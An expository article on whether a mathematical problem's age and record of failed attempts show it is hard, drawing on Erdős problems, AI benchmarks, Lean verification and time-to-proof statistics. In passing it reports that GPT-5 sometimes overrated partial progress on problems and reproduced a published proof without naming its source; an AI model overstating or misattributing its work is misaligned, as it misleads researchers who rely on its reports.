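# Age and Failed Attempts as Evidence That a Mathematical Problem Is Hard

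## The marker and the argument behind it

An open problem is a precisely stated question for which the people who keep the record know no solution. Mathematics has many, and some are very old. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742. When a problem has stood for decades and capable mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it, it is natural to conclude that it is hard, perhaps too hard for people. This inference matters to researchers who test AI systems, because they want problems harder than any that people have solved, and age and failed attempts look like a way to find them.

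### Grading difficulty where nobody succeeds

Test makers usually rate a question's difficulty by who can answer it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by measures such as the school grade at which a person could typically answer, an expert's rating, and the number of reasoning steps in a human solution. Educational testing has a more formal method, item response theory, which estimates difficulty from solvers' successes and failures. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver an ability a and each item a difficulty d. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), so a solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time.

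None of these grades work for an item that nobody has solved. It belongs to no school grade, and it has no human solution whose steps an expert could count. The Rasch model can't give it a finite difficulty either. Suppose 100 solvers of ability 0 try an item and all fail. A difficulty of 5 makes that outcome about 51% likely, a difficulty of 10 makes it more than 99% likely, and higher values always fit slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite. The model therefore can't rank two unsolved items. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) follows the usual remedy, which is to delete such items before fitting the model. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models write problems for one another, instead keeps the estimates finite by adding a small penalty on extreme difficulties. With such a penalty, the estimate for an unsolved item amounts to a weighted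 count of failures. It is higher if more solvers, or abler ones, have failed at the item, and it is the same for any two unsolved items that the same solvers attempted.

This matters to research on easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model trained only on easier problems with reliable answers performs on hard ones. People cannot reliably label answers to questions beyond their own ability, yet they may come to depend on AI systems for exactly those questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues used the lower levels of a set of competition problems as the easy part and the upper levels as the hard part. This split stands in for a larger one, between the many problems with known solutions and unresolved challenges such as the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.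 But a strong student can still solve a competition problem. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may not carry over to unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort yields a trustworthy label. A direct test would need problems above the human ceiling, the difficulty above which no person has solved problems of a given kind. Old open problems look like a ready supply, and *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that their solutions cannot leak into a model's training data until somebody finds them.

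### Erdős, his problems and Lean

Many of the open problems now used for this purpose come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, some with cash prizes that ranged from $10 into the thousands. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website, erdosproblems.com. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) put the collection at 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026. Bloom includes problems that he finds interesting and that make sense on their own, and leaves out passing remarks at the end of technical lemmas. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure entries and leave a core of difficult problems to mark the limits of current knowledge. On that plan, a listed problem's being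 open is a sign of great difficulty only if it remains open after those methods have been tried.

An open problem has no answer key, but a tester can score attempts with the proof assistant Lean, a program that accepts a proof written in its formal language only if each step follows by its rules. The tester writes the conjecture as a Lean statement, and the solver submits a proof of the statement or of its negation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the open part of his list, adds a second program to confirm that the submission proves exactly the statement the testers wrote and uses only permitted axioms. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68.

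Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures what Erdős meant, so Bloom read each statement that Epoch AI, the research group behind the set, had translated automatically. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public library of open problems in Lean, includes easier variants as a further safeguard, because a disproof of a case known to be true would expose a faulty definition.

### The argument

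Written out in full, the inference from a record of failure to a problem beyond human reach has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The problem is truly unsolved.
2. It has stood unsolved for a long time.
3. Many capable people tried to solve it.
4. They failed because the problem is hard, and not for some other reason.
5. Therefore the problem is beyond human reach.

The first three claims can in principle be checked by searching the literature for a solution, dating the first statement of the problem and looking for papers with partial results. The claim that difficulty explains the failures is causal, so the literature can't settle it, and its strength depends on how well one can rule out other explanations. For example, few of the people who tried may have kept at it for long, they may all have known the same methods, or they may have spent years trying to prove a false statement.

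A problem's age supports the argument less than it seems to. Sixty years matter only because they give people time to try the problem and new methods time to appear. If nobody used that time, the second premise is true but adds almost nothing.

A milder form of the inference appears in a 1997 paper under Erdős's name, quoted on the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*. The paper compares some problems to marshmallows, which give a moment's pleasure, and others to acorns, which need deep new insight and grow into something large. An innocent-looking problem could be either, with no sign of which. But the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of Erdős's favorites, and the paper suggests that this "may indicate that new ideas will be needed". According to *Acorn and marshmellow in Erdös' paper*, the mathematician Ron Graham wrote the paper with Erdős's consent. Saying that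 a problem needs new ideas is a much weaker claim than saying it is out of reach, since people do have new ideas.

Makers of AI benchmarks rely on the argument to different degrees. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites, and they describe the test as difficult "by construction". They also required each question to be at least two years old and to have a minimum number of views and votes, then used language models and human reviewers to filter the remaining questions for difficulty. Views are a weak substitute for attempts, since a reader may look at a question without trying to answer it.

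Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has stricter requirements. Even in its lowest tier, each problem was posed at least ten years ago and has been worked on by at least two independent teams, according to the FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Two members of the collection's editorial board differ on how well this ensures that the problems are hard. In the commentary in *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik calls the problems' open status a "strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. Bloom writes there that the serious study behind each problem "hopefully means" that it is at least somewhat difficult, but adds that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until someone found a short and elegant proof. Romik's confidence is easier to defend for this collection than for open problems in general, because its editors had already screened for attempts, but Bloom's caution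 applies even after that screening.

### Two problems of the same age

A problem can be old without many people having tried to solve it, as two invented examples show. Both problems were first stated in 1966 and are still open 60 years later. The famous one carries its author's name and appears in textbooks. Forty papers prove special cases of it, and two generations of specialists have spent years on it. The forgotten one is a single sentence at the end of a conference paper about something else. Its author never returned to it, and one reader spent an afternoon on it in 1971 before moving on.

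A list sorted by age would put the famous problem and the forgotten one side by side. The first three premises are secure for the famous problem, because so many people watch it that a solution is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the forgotten problem even the first premise is doubtful, because a proof may sit in a paper whose author had never heard of the question. And since almost nobody tried the problem, there are hardly any failed attempts that difficulty could explain. It could still be the harder of the two, since its history would look the same whether it was hard or easy.

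Suppose an AI system solves the forgotten problem. A tester who had selected it by age would record a success beyond human ability, though a competent doctoral student might have solved it in a free month. The famous problem is a much better candidate, but the explanation can fail there too. If all forty papers use the same technique, and that technique cannot reach the full result, the record reflects the limits of the technique more than those of the people who used it.

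There are many forgotten problems of this sort. *OEIS Open* is a benchmark of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number sequences such as the primes. Mathematicians proposed the conjectures and volunteer editors approved them, so they are legitimate open problems, but the benchmark's creators think most have probably received little attention.

### What "beyond human reach" can mean

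The conclusion of the argument has at least three readings, and they need very different evidence.

- On the historical reading, nobody has solved the problem.
- On the budget reading, nobody would solve it within a stated amount of further work, such as ten researcher-years.
- On the absolute reading, no person ever could solve it.

The historical reading follows from the first premise alone, and age and failed attempts add nothing to it. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a version of this reading when they place their 82 problems in mathematics and physics beyond the frontier documented in the expert literature at the time of selection. The problems range from Goldbach's conjecture to a question first posted in 2025. Both lie beyond that frontier, but this does not show that they are equally hard.

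A claim on the budget reading is a forecast, and past attempts can be evidence for or against it. The claim has no definite content until somebody names the budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that mathematicians who contributed to the pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems made forecasts of roughly this kind. They guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. The lowest guess was one to four weeks, and the highest was three to ten years. The contributors warned that the guesses might be no better than noise. If the guesses are right, though, the best-placed person would have an even chance of solving some of these problems within about a month, even though other professionals had tried and failed. Such a problem is beyond human reach on the historical reading but well within it on the budget reading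 if the budget is a few years.

No number of failed attempts can show that a problem is hard in the absolute sense, meaning that no person could ever solve it, because the next person to try may bring a method that none of the others had. Showing that would take an argument about the problem itself, for instance that its shortest proof is too long for anyone to find or follow. Logicians have shown something close for the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. But mathematicians count that result, established by 1963, as an answer, so people did settle the problem.

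### Difficulty for whom

The argument also infers that a problem is hard in general because it was hard for the people who tried it. Past failures are evidence about solvers with human training and memory, using the methods of their time. Different problems may be hard for an AI system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) warns that chess puzzles, whose ratings reflect human results, can be easy for people but hard for a model, or the reverse.

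Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They fitted a Rasch model to thousands of language models' results on each of six question sets, then compared the resulting difficulties with human-based measures. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on competition problems. Hase and colleagues, however, found that model accuracy fell as questions became harder by each human measure they tried. These findings are compatible because models can do worse on average on questions people call hard even if human ratings rank individual questions poorly. Both findings come from questions that people can answer, so applying either to open problems is an extrapolation.

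Tasks that are hard for every solver make poor test items. Many of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems ask for a mathematical object with certain properties. For some of them, no such object may exist, or every such object may be too large for a computer to check. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution in the form requested. People and machines will always fail at those problems, and their failures will look the same as failures at a problem that is solvable but very hard.

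## What it means for a problem to be listed as open

The argument's first premise is that the problem is unsolved. Testers usually rely on a list for this, but a list can be wrong. On erdosproblems.com, Bloom attaches a disclaimer to open problems saying that the status reflects his current belief. He warns that he may have missed papers that solve the problem, and he asks readers to search the literature themselves before they put much effort into it.

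The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke define "open" more exactly in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). They write that in practice it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. On 31 October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

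Sawhney had learned this as a graduate student. He spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem, but eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", could refer to any of hundreds of problems, so it is little help to someone looking for a particular one.

The number of open problems also depends on which labels one counts. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, noted that the site's database has several labels besides "open" for unsettled or unusual cases, and that its colors group "verifiable" and "falsifiable" problems with the open ones. By 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems, of which 645 were open or unresolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The resolved total had therefore risen by about 156 in a year. The total also rises when somebody finds an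 old solution or when Bloom adds a problem that already has one, so the increase does not equal the number of problems people and machines solved that year.

### The October 2025 announcement

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and noticed problem #339, which looked too easy to still be open. The problem starts from a set A of whole numbers such that every large enough integer is a sum of at most r members of A. In 1980, Erdős and Ron Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a fixed share of all integers. The question appeared in a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, so checking them by hand for an answer would have taken very long. Participants in the site's forum had discussed the problem without finding a solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing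 math?*, Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches and decided to try it on this problem. Given only a screenshot of the problem's page, GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first query.

Sawhney then contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI. They ran GPT-5 on every problem that the site listed as open. For each one, they gave it a link or a screenshot and asked it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems, in one case to the second half of a two-part question, and notable partial progress on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke checked the references by hand and found no invented ones, though GPT-5 sometimes overrated the partial progress.

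According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them "open for decades". In *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) recounts the reaction. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing." The original post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized. A month later Weil was a co-author of the GPT-5 science paper, which presents the ten solutions as results of a literature search.

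Calling a problem "open for decades" is the simplest way to use age as evidence of difficulty, but the papers that GPT-5 found show that this can greatly overstate how long a problem was open. Erdős and two co-authors posed problem #1043 in 1958, so it appeared from the list to have been open for 67 years, but Christian Pommerenke had solved it in 1961. Problem #515, from 1961, appeared to have been open for 64 years, but a paper had settled it in 1984.

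### How a published solution stays hidden

The solution to #515 was hard to find because the 1984 paper containing it uses different terms and proves something more general. Erdős had asked whether, for every entire function f (a function defined and smooth on the whole complex plane) that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every λ > 0. The paper concerns integrals of e<sup>−F</sup>, where F belongs to a broad class called subharmonic functions, which includes log |f| and its positive multiples. Setting F = λ log |f| gives e<sup>−F</sup> = |f|<sup>−λ</sup>, which is the function in Erdős's integral. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his question, so a search for either would miss it. A reader must also check how the paper defines "subharmonic", because log |f| drops to minus infinity wherever f is zero, and the theorem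 applies only if the definition allows that. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that had already pointed out the connection, on page 27, but the list had not been updated to include it.

Sometimes a published theorem implies the answer to a problem, but nobody has recorded the last step. This happened with a partial version of #750, a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. The partial version requires a graph of infinite chromatic number, meaning that no finite number of colors is enough to give connected points different colors, in which any m points include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no lines between them. A 1982 paper had shown that such a graph exists in which any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that form a bipartite piece, meaning they split into two groups with no lines inside either group. The larger group therefore has at least (1 − ε)m/2 points,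 which is more than Erdős needed. GPT-5 supplied this easy step without being prompted for it, which an ordinary search engine would not have done.

Pommerenke's answer to #1043 was hidden in another way. The question was whether the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1 always casts a shadow of length at most 2 on some line. He gave an example whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line, so the answer is no. But he put it in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, overlooked it. Scientific American describes a similar case, in which Google's Gemini model found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solved problem #1089.

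Specialists can miss a solution to their own question too. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how many checks an error-correcting code needs if it must avoid a certain family of patterns. GPT-5 gave them a proof of a lower bound, and they found a construction that matched it exactly. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's argument without naming the source. An AI system's solution to a problem listed as open may therefore be evidence that someone had already solved it.

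The rate of such errors is uncertain. The first pass with GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten of roughly 700 open entries, or about 1.4%. But by early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved column, and Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. If that means more than half of the problems, at least 50 already had solutions, or about 7% of the entries open in October. This figure is rough because the list was growing at the same time, but it suggests that the first pass missed most of the existing solutions.

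### When the wording is at fault

A listed problem can also differ from the one its author meant to pose. Sawhney and Sellke found a misprint in #1041 during their search. Problem #124 had a more serious error. Erdős stated it in three papers but left out a condition in two of them, and without that condition the answer followed from a known result. Nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, on the problem, and it proved the weaker version within hours.

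Problem #728 shows how much work it can take to recover the intended question. Erdős and three co-authors published it in 1975. They wanted to know how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If the question is only whether the gap can exceed any given multiple of log n, with a and b each at least a small fixed fraction of n, then one can take a = b = n. The gap is then n, which outgrows any multiple of log n, and both products equal n! n!, so the first divides the second. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page of the Formal Conjectures library, notes that the version displayed on the site was trivial in this way, because it did not require a + b to be close to n.

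On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes it as a proof of a tightened version of the problem. But the site's statement of the problem was vague, and it was unclear whether Erdős had meant this version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that participants in the site's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result and worked out which version they considered the real problem.

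The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. The theorem is that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples (a, b, n) satisfy the divisibility condition with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n and both a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n. The upper limit on a and b excludes the trivial choice a = b = n. Erdős could not confirm that he had meant this, so the intended version is a reconstruction by the people who now study his problems.

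A forum participant known as KoishiChan then searched for an earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found one for problems that AI systems had supposedly solved, but this time found nothing. Sothanaphan adds that no search can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist. The mathematician Terence Tao thinks the faulty wording helps explain the gap in the literature, since the intended version had existed for only a few months. By the definition used here, #728 was about 50 years old when Aristotle solved it, but for nearly all of that time the question as stated was trivial or unclear.

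Participants also asked Carl Pomerance, who had published a closely related paper in 2015. Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k turns the problem into showing that one binomial coefficient, (m + k)!/(m! k!), divides another, (2m)!/(m! m!). Pomerance's paper and the AI proof both use Kummer's theorem, which implies that the number of times a prime p divides the second coefficient equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For m = 3, the coefficient is 20, which is divisible by 2 twice, and adding binary 11 to itself produces two carries. The AI proof shows that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

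On 11 January Pomerance replied that a modification of his 2015 argument should give a similar result. He then proved the divisibility for almost all m in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, with gaps k up to e<sup>0.8√(log m)</sup>, which grows much faster than log m. So #728 was probably unsolved in January 2026, as the site said, yet Pomerance could extend his 11-year-old argument to cover it soon after somebody asked him.

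The same argument, with small changes, also solves problems #729 and #401, which AI systems solved on 10 and 11 January. The site lists three problems, but their solutions largely share one idea, so a tester who counts them as three independent successes is overcounting.

### An audit of a larger list

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gathered 12,151 records of research problems from 62 collections. They label 50.7% of them open and 46.0% unassessed. Most of the unassessed records come from sources that don't give a problem's current status, such as old workshop lists. The label "open" repeats what the source claimed on a stated date, and Yao and colleagues did not verify it. They know the year the problem was posed for only 27.9% of the records. For the rest, anyone who wanted to use age as a sign of difficulty would first have to find out when the problem was posed.

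A smaller set, checked much more carefully, contains 200 mathematics problems, of which 110 have solutions from 2026 and 90 are still open. A problem entered the solved group only if it was public before its solution appeared, the solution settled exactly the question posed and not just a special case, and the reviewers found no earlier solution.

When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier version with 90 problems, they changed the status of six. They removed two from the solved category. One was problem 11.9 of the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of questions in group theory, because the literature already contained its answer. The other was Kourovka 13.23. A preprint claimed to solve it by constructing a group, but they found that the group had a symmetry that invalidated the claim. They moved four more problems from open to solved because solutions had appeared in 2026: the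 Beck–Fiala conjecture, the Tu–Deng conjecture, Kourovka 20.76 and the irrationality of ζ(5), the sum of 1/n<sup>5</sup> over all positive whole numbers n.

A second reviewer tried to overturn each new candidate and rejected five. Four duplicated, overlapped with, or were special cases of problems already in the set. The fifth was a formal version of Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many countable models a logical theory can have. That version was only about the size of a set and follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, so it missed what logicians find difficult.

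Six changes among 90 problems is a higher rate than the first GPT-5 search found on Bloom's list, but the two figures measure different things, since most of the six were recent solutions. The audit may also have missed some errors, because AI agents did much of the reviewing and Yao and colleagues say their search for earlier solutions was not exhaustive.

### What a status check must include

After Sawhney and Sellke's work, Bloom, Tao and others began to report searches that found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call such a result a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. Its strength depends on how often a search would find a solution that exists. Suppose that 10% of open entries have a published solution and that a careful search finds it 80% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9),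 or about 2%. A second, independent search that also found nothing would lower it to about 0.4%. But searches with two language models are not independent if both rely on the same online papers, because both could miss the same result. For example, after an AI system helped solve problem #281, KoishiChan found that an older theorem by Rogers offered a short route to the answer. Few papers cite that theorem, and it does not seem to be available online.

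Before a tester gives any weight to a problem's age, the check should therefore cover at least the following.

1. Find the original statement and compare it with later versions by the same author. If they differ, or if the wording is vague, ask people who know the subject which version they consider the real problem.
2. Try to solve the problem cheaply. Test extreme values, such as a = b = n in #728, and try to disprove the statement as well as prove it.
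3. Search by mathematical content as well as by the problem's name. Include more general theorems, other fields' terms, papers in other languages and remarks outside the main results, and ask the authors of the closest papers.
4. Look for other entries that are equivalent to the problem or that the same argument would solve, and count them together.
5. Record the date of the check and repeat it before a test begins.
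6. If an AI system solves the problem, search again using the ideas in its proof. Lean cannot check whether a proof is new.

The check also determines the year from which to count the problem's age. If the wording changed in a way that matters, the tester should record both the year of the original question and the year the corrected version became public, because nobody could have attempted the corrected version before then.

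## Age: how long problems stay open and what that predicts

Once a status check has established the year a problem first appeared, we can calculate its age. But that age is evidence of difficulty only if old problems are less likely than young ones to be solved in the coming years. Several researchers have looked for this pattern in records of time-to-proof, a problem's age when it is solved.

### From 18 problems to 144

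In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in New Scientist that P versus NP had a roughly 50% chance of being settled by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They based their estimate on how long 18 other mathematical problems had taken to solve. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. One reader objected that the method considered only solved problems, which could bias the sample. A critic then argued in the magazine that the method also assumed a stable process, even though there were now far more mathematicians and they had computers and the internet.

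Hisano and Sornette tried again with a larger sample that included open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 that they could not date. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

The number of new conjectures on this list grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. At that rate, the number triples every 55 years, so for each conjecture from 110 years ago there are about three from 55 years ago and nine from today. Most of the conjectures are too recent to have had a long wait, so most recorded waits are short whatever the true distribution of times to proof. To allow for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated a stream of conjectures that grew by 2% a year, drew a time to proof for each one from a candidate distribution, and compared the result with the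 real list.

Under the constant-rate model, every open problem has the same chance of being solved each year, however old it is. The best-fitting rate was 0.01 a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, with half of all problems solved within 69. Hisano and Sornette could not reject this model, and they preferred it for its simplicity over three other distributions that fitted about as well. One of those was the lognormal distribution, under which a problem's yearly chance of being solved eventually falls as it ages. The data therefore don't settle whether a problem's age affects its chance of being solved.

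Hisano and Sornette suspected that the list was missing many conjectures with short or medium waits, so they fitted their models only to times of at least 20 years. That was a reasonable way to handle an incomplete record, but it made the difference especially hard to see. If easy problems get solved early, the pattern would show most clearly in the first 20 years.

Hisano and Sornette's forecast for P versus NP shows how easily one can misuse a constant rate. They gave a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. This equals 1 − e<sup>−0.53</sup>, the chance that a problem is solved within 53 years of its first statement. The 53 years run from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated P versus NP precisely. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and under a constant rate, years already passed don't change the chance of a solution in later years. The chance for the remaining 12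 years is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%. Hisano and Sornette also wanted to allow for a growing number of mathematicians, but letting the rate rise by 2% a year from 2012 raises the chance only to about 13%. P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024.

*Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* openly acknowledges how little its data can support. The paper had a different title before it appeared in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 2014.

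### Counting the problems that are still open

A conjecture from 1970 that was still open in 2020 has a time-to-proof of more than 50 years, but nobody knows how much more. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving out such cases makes the time-to-proof look too short, because the problems that take longest are the most likely to be left out. Counting the conjecture as proved in 2020 also underestimates the time.

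The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research, uses each censored case for as long as it is on record. At each age when a problem was solved, it calculates what fraction of the problems still open just before then stayed open. The product of these fractions up to a given age estimates the share of problems that stay open past that age.

In an invented example of five conjectures, mathematicians solved one at age 10 and another at age 40, and the other three are still open at ages 25, 60 and 90. Four of the five stayed open past age 10, so the estimated share still open after that age is 4/5. The 25-year-old problem then leaves the calculation because it has not yet reached a later age. At age 40, one of the three remaining problems is solved, so the estimate falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%. Averaging only the two solved cases would suggest that a typical conjecture takes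 25 years to solve.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2020, reports a curve of this kind. The group had collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the estimates closely. This is again a constant-rate model, but with a rate of about 0.006 a year and an average wait of about 169 years. The page's summary rounds the half-life to about 100 years, while the 100 years in Hisano and Sornette's paper is an average wait, equivalent to a half-life of 69 years. The two analyses, both of conjectures from Wikipedia, differ by a factor of about 1.7.

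Bergal lists several ways memory could distort the curve. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make old problems look easier than they were. Especially hard conjectures may also be more likely to become famous, which would make waits look longer. The far end of the curve rests on few cases, and its last point, at 750 years, drops to zero. The fit omits that point because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

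### When age carries information

If an open problem has a constant solution rate of 0.01 a year, its chance of being solved in the next five years is 1 − e<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 4.9%, whether it was posed last week or 500 years ago. If all problems had this same rate, the second premise of the argument would be worthless, because sorting problems by age would be no better than ordering them at random.

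Age becomes informative when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all new problems are easy, with a 5% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 0.5% chance. After 50 years, about 8% of the easy problems and 78% of the hard ones are still open. Easy problems then make up only 9% of the open problems, and the average yearly chance of a solution has fallen from 2.75% to about 0.9%. The average has fallen because most of the easy problems have been solved, not because any problem has become harder.

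By year 100, easy problems make up only 1% of the problems still open, so a 200-year-old problem is only slightly more likely to be hard than a 100-year-old one.

Laplace's rule of succession expresses a similar idea without fixing the groups in advance. It treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance p of success, and it starts by considering every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each year without a solution makes high values of p less credible. After T such years, the chance of a solution in the following year is 1/(T + 2), and the chance that the problem stays open for k more years is

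(T + 1)/(T + 2) × (T + 2)/(T + 3) × … × (T + k)/(T + k + 1) = (T + 1)/(T + k + 1).

The chance that a problem open for T years will be solved within the next k years is therefore k/(T + k + 1). For k = 5, this is 5/56 for a problem open for 50 years and 5/206 for one open for 200.

| Age of the problem | Constant rate of 0.01 | Easy and hard groups | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.9% | 10.3% | 31.3% |
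| 50 years | 4.9% | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| 100 years | 4.9% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 200 years | 4.9% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

*Chance of a solution in the next five years under three models.*

The 31.3% figure for a ten-year-old problem is implausibly high for a serious conjecture. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the rule in effect adds one imaginary success to the record, so it is too optimistic when few years have passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

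The estimate also depends on the unit of time. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 when the whole decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 when each year does. Sevilla and Erdil remove the problem by dividing time into ever smaller trials. After T years without a success, the chance of one within the next t years then becomes t/(T + t). The correction is tiny for old conjectures. For a problem open for 50 years, the chance of a solution within the next five rises from 8.9% to 9.1%.

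Lipton (2019), with his fellow computer scientist Ken Regan, described a puzzle based on the same formula in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*. Suppose you come across a conjecture at a random moment in the time it stays open. There is a 75% chance that you are not in the last quarter of that time, and so that the conjecture will stay open for at least another third of its present age. For an 87-year-old conjecture, that is 29 more years. But if the conjecture has a constant 1% chance of being resolved each year, its chance of lasting 29 more years is 0.99<sup>29</sup>, slightly under 75%, and the gap widens over longer periods. For a 100-year-old conjecture, the chance of lasting another 50 years is about 67% by the random-moment argument and about 61% by the constant rate. Lipton concluded that something must invalidate at least one of the two methods.

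The random-moment argument and Sevilla and Erdil's formula both give a chance of T/(T + t) that a problem stays open for t more years. Both treat the problem's rate as unknown, so a long wait is evidence that the rate is low. The constant-rate model instead assumes that the rate is known to be 0.01, so the wait adds no information about it.

### A forecast for 206 conjectures

Nuño Sempere set up a direct test of Laplace's rule in *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022). Sempere took the open problems on a Wikipedia list as of 1 November 2022 and recorded when each one first appeared, approximating where necessary. *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2023) explains the selection. The final set of 206 left out conjectures without a full article or a substantial section in another article, because their dates and later solutions would be too hard to trace. It also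 left out many conjectures about primes. Where several problems were equivalent, Sempere used the oldest version.

Sempere then applied the rule to each conjecture and simulated how many would be solved. The 90% ranges were 6 to 16 solutions within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. The averages, based on totals recorded in Sempere's code, were about 10.7, 17.2 and 31.2. A constant rate of 0.01 would predict about 6, 10 and 20 for the same conjectures, so the number actually solved could help to choose between the two forecasts.

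A total near the forecast would be weaker evidence on whether age matters, because a constant rate of 0.017 a year would also give about 17 solutions in five years. Testing the effect of age would require checking whether the younger of the 206 conjectures were solved more often than the older ones. Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years and to become more skeptical of the rule if the total fell far outside the forecast range. The simulation treated the conjectures as independent, so its range is too narrow if a new method can solve many of them at once.

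### Why a steady curve is weak evidence

The two exponential fits could arise if all conjectures shared one solution rate, which would make age uninformative, but they could also arise if problems differed widely in difficulty. As the easy problems are solved, the average chance of a solution among the rest falls. If mathematicians put more work into each open problem, or bring better methods, the chance rises again, and the two effects can cancel. Nobody has measured whether the work per problem rose, and it may not have, because the number of conjectures grew along with the number of mathematicians.

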